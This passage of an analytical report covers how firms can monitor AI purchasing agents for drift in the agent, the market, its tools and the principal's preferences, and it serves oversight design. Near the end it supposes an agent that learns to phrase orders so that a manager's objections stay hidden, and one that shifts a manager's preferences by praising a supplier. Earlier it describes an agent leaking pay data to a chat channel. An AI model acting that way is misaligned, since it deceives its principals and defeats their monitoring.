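Mishra and Sharad suggest that an investigator could divide the events by trace or by tool, with the Drive events in one group and the rest in the other. In this example the two divisions are the same, because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else. A different division supports their point, because the same log could come from either of two pairs of delegations. The four reads could belong to a delegation to research a topic, and the post and the write to a delegation to publish the results. Alternatively, the three Drive events could belong to a delegation to update a report, and the other three to a delegation to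 answer a colleague.

If no recorded field depends on the delegation, reassigning an event from one delegation to the other leaves the log unchanged. With six events and two delegations, all 64 possible assignments are therefore consistent with the log.

Session numbers do not solve the problem, because one delegation can produce several sessions when an agent retries a task or sub-agents open their own. A plain session number also does not show which agent passed its authority to which. Mishra and Sharad propose putting a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway attaches a delegation identifier to every call, ties it to an authenticated principal, records any parent delegation, and marks the call as unknown if the identifier is missing. It cannot record actions that bypass it.

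Without this link, normal activity under the other authorizations dilutes a harmful change under one. Suppose the share of bad purchases under one authorization rises from 2 to 12 percent, but that authorization accounts for only a tenth of the agent's purchases. In the combined log, the share rises from 2 to 3 percent. With an ARL of 10,000, the first-order delay grows from 77 purchases under the affected authorization to about 416, or about 4,160 purchases across all authorizations. The firm also could not tell from the alarm which authorization to review.

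Once the identifiers are in place, Mishra and Sharad's monitor can also flag what they call execution drift under fixed authorization. In their example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales, and the agent also reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a broad chat channel. The monitor flags new combinations of tool, action, resource type and sensitivity that no new approval covers. This is again behaviour drift, and the monitor would not distinguish an overpriced order from a fairly priced one, because both have the same combination.

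### When the agent behaves as before and the market does not

Suppose that in case A the agent has a regular supplier that charges about $10 a unit. The market price falls to $6, but the supplier keeps quoting $10 and the agent keeps accepting, which wastes $4,000 on each order of 1,000 units. The agent still calls the same tools in the same order, pays the same amounts and receives the parts on time. Fernandez's score and both of RiskGate's channels therefore stay the same, and the agent stays within every limit.

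Suppose the agent adapts well by asking for two quotes per order instead of one. Quote requests rise from half of its calls to two-thirds. In the earlier example, the tool channel would raise an alarm after about 120 calls. A manager who took the alarm as a sign of misbehavior might make the agent return to its old, more expensive routine.

Recording prices as well as tool calls does not fix this, as the table shows. The first monitor tracks what the agent pays, the second tracks the market price, and the third tracks the gap between them.

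| What happens | Price paid | Market price | Gap between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market falls to $6, agent still pays $10 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Market falls to $6, agent bargains down to $6 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Market stays at $10, updated agent pays $11.50 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Supplier becomes unlawful, prices unchanged | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

A monitor of the price paid raises an alarm when the agent bargains but not when it overpays. A monitor of the market price correctly shows in both cases that the $12 cap no longer fits. The gap between the two prices shows whether the firm is losing money, and it also reveals when an agent has become careless in a steady market. A firm would probably want to track both the market price and the gap. Neither helps identify an unlawful supplier, so the firm has to check the sanctions list for that.

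An alarm from an agent that has adapted well is still a clue that the market has changed, but usually a weak one. Suppose the agent orders whenever a quote is at or below $12, and a monitor records only whether it orders. When quotes average $10 with a standard deviation of $1, the agent orders after 97.7 percent of them. When the average falls to $6, it orders after practically all of them. The KL divergence between the two patterns of ordering is 0.023, compared with 8 for the quotes themselves. With an ARL of 10,000, detecting the change from the orders takes about 400 quotes, to a first-order approximation, whereas a CUSUM on the quotes needs one or two.

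The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that if the agent has not changed, its reactions to market quotes cannot carry more evidence of a market change than the quotes do. A firm that can get the market data directly therefore has no reason to infer market changes from the agent's behaviour. It still needs to monitor behaviour to detect changes in the agent, such as a new underlying model.

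### Tools that change without a new version number

Market prices and sanctions lists are public, but some things an agent depends on, such as its tools, are harder to observe. Many agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A firm usually approves a tool based on its description and version number.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, checked what the tools return. They recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 published servers to a fixed set of test requests, then sent the same requests eleven times over the next 77 days. After removing details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps, they computed a distance from 0 to 1 between each tool's old and new responses. They counted a tool as changed only if this distance was larger than the distance between its responses to repeated requests on the first day.

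Seven of the 59 tools changed, although every recorded version number stayed the same. Three were weather tools, which are supposed to return new data. Three others gave differently worded error messages after the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers, because the installer had picked up a different release of a supporting library. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its responses and the original ones rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server did not change. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

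It's not obvious that any of these changes would lead a firm to withdraw permission for the tool. The weather tools were working as intended, and new wording in an error message matters only to software that depends on the old wording. So monitoring the world, like monitoring prices, picks up many real changes that are harmless. It can also pick up measurement errors, as when an eighth tool appeared to change because somebody had renamed a folder on the researchers' computer.

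Harmful changes can be very hard to notice from the agent's side. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with copies that had the same descriptions but returned wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check. This affected 15 tasks, but the benchmark still scored every task as a success. When test requests screened the tools first, the agent received 20 wrong values in 1,159 checkable calls, and nine tasks were affected. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose altered behaviour none of the test requests had triggered, so the data contained no trace of the change and better statistics would not have helped.

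Public registries are a poor substitute for testing. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records for the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. None of the records contains the definitions of a server's tools, because the registry's format has no place for them. A firm could not learn from the registry that a tool had gained a new function.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured how the registry's descriptions changed over 89 days. About 3.3 percent of description texts changed within 30 days. Among servers already in the registry, rechecking only the 5 percent that had changed most in the past caught about 20 percent of those whose descriptions changed later. A firm whose agents use a few dozen tools would do better to test all of them regularly than to guess which ones will change.

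### From each limit to the assumption behind it

A firm could monitor thousands of things about the world, but each extra signal adds false alarms. Safety engineers narrow the choice by monitoring the assumptions a safeguard depends on. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* describes a leading indicator as a warning that an assumption is becoming vulnerable. It recommends choosing assumptions by whether their failure is plausible, not by how likely it seems, because people are prone to bias when they judge likelihood. A manager who has bought from the same supplier for ten years may think sanctions are too unlikely to monitor, but would have to admit that they are possible.

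An aviation example from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) traces a hazard to an indicator. The hazard is uncontrolled flight, which can occur when a pilot pitches the aircraft up at low speed, mistakenly believing that the automatic throttle is holding the speed. An existing safeguard relies on the assumption that both pilots' flight directors, the displays that guide them in steering, will be switched off together. The indicator therefore compares the two switches in recorded flight data. In a second example, the assumption is that maintenance technicians override a warning only when the parts catalogue is out of date, so the indicator compares overrides with catalogue updates. A rise in overrides alone would be ambiguous, just as a change in the price paid is ambiguous without the market price.

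Developers of autonomous vehicles do something similar with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes indicators, defined in the safety guidelines UL 4600, for checking whether the assumptions in such an argument hold in operation. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Hawkins and Ryan Conmy identify what to monitor by systematically challenging the safety case. The equivalent for an authorization would be to ask what would make each of its limits wrong.

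*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends writing down five things for each monitored condition:

- the assumption
- the signal and how often it updates
- the threshold
- the response and its deadline
- the person or body responsible

The table does this for four parts of the purchasing authorization and assumes that the firm also limits orders to 1,000 units. The thresholds are illustrative.

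| Limit or permission | Assumption behind it | Signal | Threshold | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price cap of $12 | The market price stays near $10 | Market quotes, daily | A CUSUM designed for a $1 fall raises an alarm | The purchasing manager reviews the cap within a day |
| No approval needed below the cap | The agent bargains as well as it did at first | Price paid minus market price, every order | The average gap grows by 50 cents | The agent asks the manager before each order until the manager has found the cause |
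| At most 1,000 units per order | The factory uses about 1,000 units a month | Stock of the component, weekly | Stock exceeds two months' use | The agent stops ordering and a planner sets a new quantity that week |
| Use of the supplier's ordering tool | The tool works as it did when the firm approved it | Replies to saved test requests, daily | A reply changes by more than its usual variation | An engineer tests the tool before the next order |

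The firm could write some of these assumptions into the authorization as conditions, though monitoring suits the noisy ones better. The firm can also use the tracing to decide what to review after an alarm. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links each monitor to the parts of the safety argument that depend on it, so that engineers can recheck only those parts. If the market price falls, the purchasing manager would review the cap and could ignore the test requests for the ordering tool.

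This method comes from work on vehicles, aircraft and robots, where its record is mixed. Even *A systems approach to risk management* reports that earlier efforts to develop leading indicators had only limited success. Like explicit conditions, the tracing also misses changes nobody foresaw, such as the import duty in the earlier example.

A monitor can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the price feed breaks and repeats $10.00 every day. In the CUSUM designed for a fall to $9, each of those quotes contributes −0.5, so the running sum stays at zero however far the real price falls, and the chart looks better than it ever did with real data. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that a monitor classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown, with missing or outdated evidence counting as unknown. The firm could treat the price as unknown whenever the feed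 has not updated for two days or has repeated the same figure for a week, and have the agent ask before buying until the feed works again.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* also points out that periodic monitoring cannot protect against an assumption failing just before an irreversible action, such as a payment to a newly sanctioned supplier. The market price can also move between two readings, but a day of overpaying costs little, so a daily reading is enough. The firm therefore has to compare how fast each assumption can fail with how much harm the agent can do before the next reading.

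## Whether a change in the principal's preferences can be detected

Every row of the monitoring table above also depends on the assumption that the firm still wants the component. In case C, that assumption becomes false on the day the managers decide to leave the product line, but none of the signals in the table changes that day. Stock would build up only after the factory stopped using the component, which could be months later.

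Until then, market quotes, prices paid, deliveries and tool replies have the same distribution as before the decision. Because f₁ is identical to f₀, each observation adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence is zero and the first-order delay, ln(ARL)/KL, is infinite. A better detector would not help, even a language model that reads the whole log, because every detector computes its alarm from the data, perhaps with some randomness of its own. The time of the alarm therefore has the same distribution whether or not the firm has changed its mind.

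A detector can do better only if it reads data that depend on what the principal wants, such as the principal's choices, corrections, complaints or answers to questions. Delegation makes these data scarce. When a manager placed every order, a cancelled order would have revealed the change within days, but once the agent places the orders, the log mostly records the agent's choices. The firm uses the agent so that nobody has to look at the orders, and only people who look at them can correct them or complain.

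### What choices reveal about preferences

Even a full record of the principal's choices may not show what the principal wants. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. For example, a manager who stops buying from a supplier may dislike the parts or may expect the supplier to go bankrupt.

A change in the available options can look like a change in preferences too. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write a consumer's utility as v(q) + αq, where q is the quantity of a good, v stays fixed and α shifts with the consumer's taste. If λ is the value of an extra dollar, the consumer behaves exactly like someone with unchanged tastes who faces a different price:

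virtual price = actual price − α/λ

Suppose a manager cuts the monthly order for a component from 1,000 units to 600 while the market price stays at $10. The firm may value each unit $3 less than before, or it may be paying a $3 import duty that the log doesn't record. The purchases would be the same either way, but the agent should buy less from any supplier if the firm values the component less, and look for a domestic supplier if there is a duty.

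Adams and colleagues also prove that a changing taste for a single good can explain any finite record of prices and purchases, as long as the quantity of that good differs in every period. Such a record can therefore never rule out a change in taste. Instead, they look for the smallest change that would explain the data. In British tobacco purchases since 1980, they find that tastes moved further away from tobacco among more educated people. They expected tastes to change because people had become more aware of the health risks, so their measure of taste includes new beliefs.

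Mistakes make the problem harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For a manager who approves every order, at least three explanations fit:

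- The manager wants the parts and chooses well.
- The manager wants to avoid the parts and chooses as badly as possible.
- The manager approves everything, whatever the firm wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner makes the two consistent. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Favouring simple explanations does not help, because the perverse manager is about as simple to describe as the sensible one, and the manager who approves everything may be simpler than either. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how people fail to act on their preferences, which observation alone cannot supply.

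People immediately reject the perverse manager. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, so they must share some of these assumptions. The manager who approves everything is much more plausible. Someone who renews an authorization without reading it behaves this way, and those approvals are not evidence of what the firm wants.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged.

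Some results are more optimistic, but they require the observer to assume a specific model of choice. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, in a model without unobserved differences between people, an observer can recover some of a person's utilities without knowing the person's beliefs. Recovering the rest is much harder without knowing those beliefs. An observer who has all the utilities can infer the person's beliefs from their decisions, even if the beliefs are mistaken. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that adding choices between gambles with known odds identifies utilities in principle, but that most of the gain disappears at realistic sample sizes. A principal who answers a few questions a month would supply very little data for either approach.

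However, a detector only has to show that the principal's choices have changed, and then somebody can ask why. The ambiguity causes harm when an agent acts on its own explanation without asking.

### Finding the date of a change

Economists can sometimes show that no single stable preference explains a set of choices. Suppose a manager buys brackets and hinges in two months.

| Month | Bracket price | Hinge price | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other month's purchase |
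| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | $2 | $1 | 40 brackets, 20 hinges | $100 | $80 |
| May | $1 | $2 | 20 brackets, 40 hinges | $100 | $80 |

In each month, the manager turned down the other month's purchase, although it would have cost $20 less. If the manager prefers more parts to fewer, the March choice implies that the manager preferred the March purchase, and the May choice implies the opposite. Either something changed between March and May, or one of the choices was a mistake.

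Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, use such contradictions to detect a change in preferences. They assume that the utility function jumped once, by a fixed amount per unit of each good, and test every possible date for the jump. With noisy data, they pick the date that requires the smallest adjustment to make all the choices consistent. A utility function that could change in every period would fit any record of choices, and allowing only one jump prevents this. In simulations, the method performed about as well as a CUSUM given the utility functions before and after the change.

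The method was also applied to a 2005 Yahoo game in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies. A single utility function fitted trading in Wi-Fi and WiMAX, two rival wireless standards, from 1 to 17 April but not for the whole month. The method dated the change in preferences to 18 April, which matched Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip.

One match with the news is weak evidence. The announcement gave players new information, so it may have changed their expectations rather than their tastes. The main obstacle to applying the method to authorizations is that it needs repeated choices under known prices and budgets, and an agent's principal makes few of those.

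### How often people contradict themselves

Asking questions would produce new data, but people do not always answer the same question the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people could attend up to five sessions within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

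Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. When these 404 were given the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of each person's models. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people probably did change how they made decisions, because random inconsistency alone should reduce agreement as much between sessions a day apart as between sessions a week apart.

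These changes made people harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered repeated questions and how stable their models were. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since training.

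Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as a view that develops with reflection, from noise caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. An AI system should follow the legitimate changes and ignore the noise, but it often cannot tell which is which from people's choices alone. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and taken a shortcut. The researchers conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices.

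The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices over a few days, so the figures may not apply to a manager who buys components. A manager would probably answer "do you still make this product?" more consistently than a question about who should get a kidney. Questions about trade-offs, such as how much extra to pay for faster delivery, are closer to what the study measured.

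### How many questions a detector needs

Suppose the agent keeps a record of the firm's preferences and occasionally asks the manager to choose between two options. When the preferences haven't changed, the manager's answer disagrees with the record 10 percent of the time, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found. The firm wants an ARL of 1,000 questions.

If the manager's preferences reverse completely, 90 percent of answers will disagree. The KL divergence is then:

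KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

The first-order estimate of the detection delay is ln(1,000)/1.76, or about four questions. The detector can be run on paper. It adds one point for each disagreement, subtracts one for each agreement, never goes below zero, and raises an alarm at three points. Its exact average run length to a false alarm is 1,020 questions, and from a score of zero it detects the reversal after 3.6 questions on average.

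If disagreement rises only to 20 percent, the KL divergence falls to 0.044 and the first-order estimate of the delay grows to about 156 questions, or three years at one question a week. A finer calculation gives about 60 questions, which is still more than a year.

The table shows how the first-order delay depends on how consistent the manager is to begin with.

| Usual disagreement | Disagreement rises by 10 points | Disagreement rises to 50% | Complete reversal |
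| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 111 questions | 9 | 3 |
| 10% | 156 | 14 | 4 |
| 20% | 245 | 31 | 8 |

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers from a tired manager on one Friday afternoon are not, so they provide much less evidence than ten answers given on different days.

Even after an alarm, a small rise in disagreement is hard to interpret. Boltzmann rationality, a common model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options whose values differ by d, the odds of choosing the better one are e^(βd). If disagreement rises from 10 to 20 percent, βd falls from 2.2 to 1.4. The manager may now care 37 percent less about the difference, or β may have fallen by 37 percent because the manager is paying less attention, and the answers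 fit both explanations equally well.

In this model, a manager who pays no attention answers at random, so inattention can raise disagreement to at most 50 percent. A rise to 90 percent must therefore come from a change in what the manager wants or believes. The model is a simplification, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people also err systematically, but it suggests that the changes a detector finds quickly are also the easiest to interpret.

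The ARL also doesn't account for the main burden here, which is that every question interrupts the manager. A price detector can read 1,000 quotes without bothering anybody. In case C, one direct question to the right person would settle what the firm has decided, as a scheduled renewal does, so inferring the decision from a series of indirect choices would be wasteful. Statistical detection suits gradual changes that managers might not notice in themselves, and it works best when the agent can get answers without asking, for example from edits that the manager already makes to its draft orders.

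### Assistants that act on outdated preferences

An agent with a long record of conversations might notice a changed preference without asking. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. In one example, a user who likes discussing ideas through Socratic questions becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks, but she mentions only the new job. The model has to choose which of five replies suits her now. Whenever a preference has changed and the user had expressed the old one, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

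The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread, but the average difference was small. The outdated reply made up 29.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with an expected 25 percent. Accuracy was also only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most errors in the main test therefore reflect a general difficulty with long histories. The outdated reply made up a larger share of wrong answers, 47.7 percent, in a test with shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference within the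 previous two weeks.

Two newer models often failed to infer a change in preference that the user hadn't stated. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent with the full history. When Li and colleagues gave them only the relevant conversations, the models scored 27 and 58 percent, so finding the right passage was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. People can often infer the change from the earlier preference and the conversation about the life event. Given both, a majority of three people picked the intended new preference in 87 percent of 60 cases.

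Searching the history by keyword did not help either. It found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would have. A message about becoming a chief executive does not mention discussion styles, so a search for discussion styles misses it. A purchasing agent that searched its records for the component's name could likewise miss a memo about closing a factory.

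Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMem-v3* from real behaviour instead of invented life events. They created 200 synthetic users, each by pooling and resampling the social-media activity of about ten real people, with more than a million interactions in total. They then expanded these interactions into histories across six apps, including a chatbot and a calendar. The tasks included answering questions, ranking posts and acting for the user. On tasks that checked for outdated preferences, relying on one that had expired or changed counted as an outright failure.

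The best of eight set-ups, Claude Opus 4.8 working through a coding agent, scored 53.7 percent overall. On questions asked after a preference had changed or a short-term interest had ended, scores ranged from 56.9 to 79.7 percent. GPT-5.5 had both the highest score, using a written summary of the user that it kept up to date, and the lowest, using a commercial memory product that retrieves stored facts. How an agent stores information about its principal can thus matter a lot. Ranking posts before and after a short-term interest ended was harder, with scores from 44.9 to 60.3 percent.

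The way Jiang and colleagues built these histories also shows how weak ordinary behaviour is as evidence. In nearly 64 percent of the interactions, the user skipped a post, which may mean dislike, distraction or haste. The researchers gave one point to an explicit action, such as a like, and half a point to an implicit one, such as watching to the end. They accepted a long-term preference only at 20 points from explicit actions or 50 points (100 actions) from implicit ones.

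Both benchmarks concern consumer assistants whose users left some trace of the change in the history. In case C there is no trace, so the scores don't show whether an agent could detect the change.

### Inferring a change from company news

The strongest argument that preference drift can be detected is that wishes rarely change for no reason. A firm drops a product line because demand has fallen, a rival has cut prices or a new director has arrived, and an agent that reads the news could notice these events. The news is an additional data stream whose distribution does depend on the change, so the KL divergence is no longer zero.

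But most events do not change what people want. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named experiences they had planned, and rated six related preferences on a seven-point scale before the event and about two weeks later. Li and colleagues counted a change when between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that standard, 17.5 percent of 470 events changed people's preferences, and some of those shifts may have been noise. An agent that assumed a change after every such event would be wrong more than 80 percent of the time.

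An event can still justify asking the principal. Suppose that after some company news there is the same 17.5 percent chance that the firm no longer wants the component, and so an 82.5 percent chance that it still does. By the earlier calculation, the agent should ask before ordering 1,000 units but should buy 20 without asking.

Monitoring the news does not help if the managers have told nobody about their decision, because the news then contains no sign of it beyond whatever prompted it. The firm could make case C easy to detect by giving the agent access to board minutes, but it might reasonably refuse to put its most confidential plans in a system that communicates with suppliers. As a compromise, somebody with access to the minutes could keep the agent's condition check on the production plan up to date.

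### When the agent influences its principal

All these methods treat the principal's answers as evidence of the principal's preferences, but an agent that talks to its principal every day may also change those preferences. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites studies in which conversations with chatbots changed people's opinions and goals, and warns that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

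An agent's influence on its principal can hide a real change in the principal's preferences. Suppose the manager would now object to half the agent's orders, but the agent, trained on approvals, has learned to describe them so that objections stay at the usual 10 percent. The KL divergence is then zero again.

An agent can also influence its principal's preferences. If it keeps praising one supplier, the manager may come to prefer that supplier, and a detector that compares new answers with the old record would eventually report preference drift. The report would be accurate, but the firm might not want to update the authorization to match, since the manager may have either learned something true about the supplier or heard only the favourable evidence. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their formal model. The same mathematical description of an influenced person can seem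 objectionable or desirable depending on the story behind it, so it may not be possible to decide from the mathematics alone which wishes should count.

A firm can reduce the problem by keeping the agent out of the measurement. A separate program could ask the questions in fixed wording, with competing quotes that the agent did not select. The firm could also ask the same questions of a second manager who does not read the agent's messages. If both managers' answers change, the cause is probably firm-wide, such as a new strategy. If only the answers of the manager who works with the agent change, the agent's influence is a more likely explanation, though that manager may also have learned more about the supplier.

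Randomly choosing which managers work with the agent would make the comparison more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar trials that followed chatbot users for three or four weeks. They note that participants tend to drop out, and that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. A firm would also need enough managers for a fair comparison, and managers talk to one another. An individual principal has no second manager for comparison. The best substitute may be for the principal to write down what they want and why before the agent starts work, then check later which of those reasons still hold.
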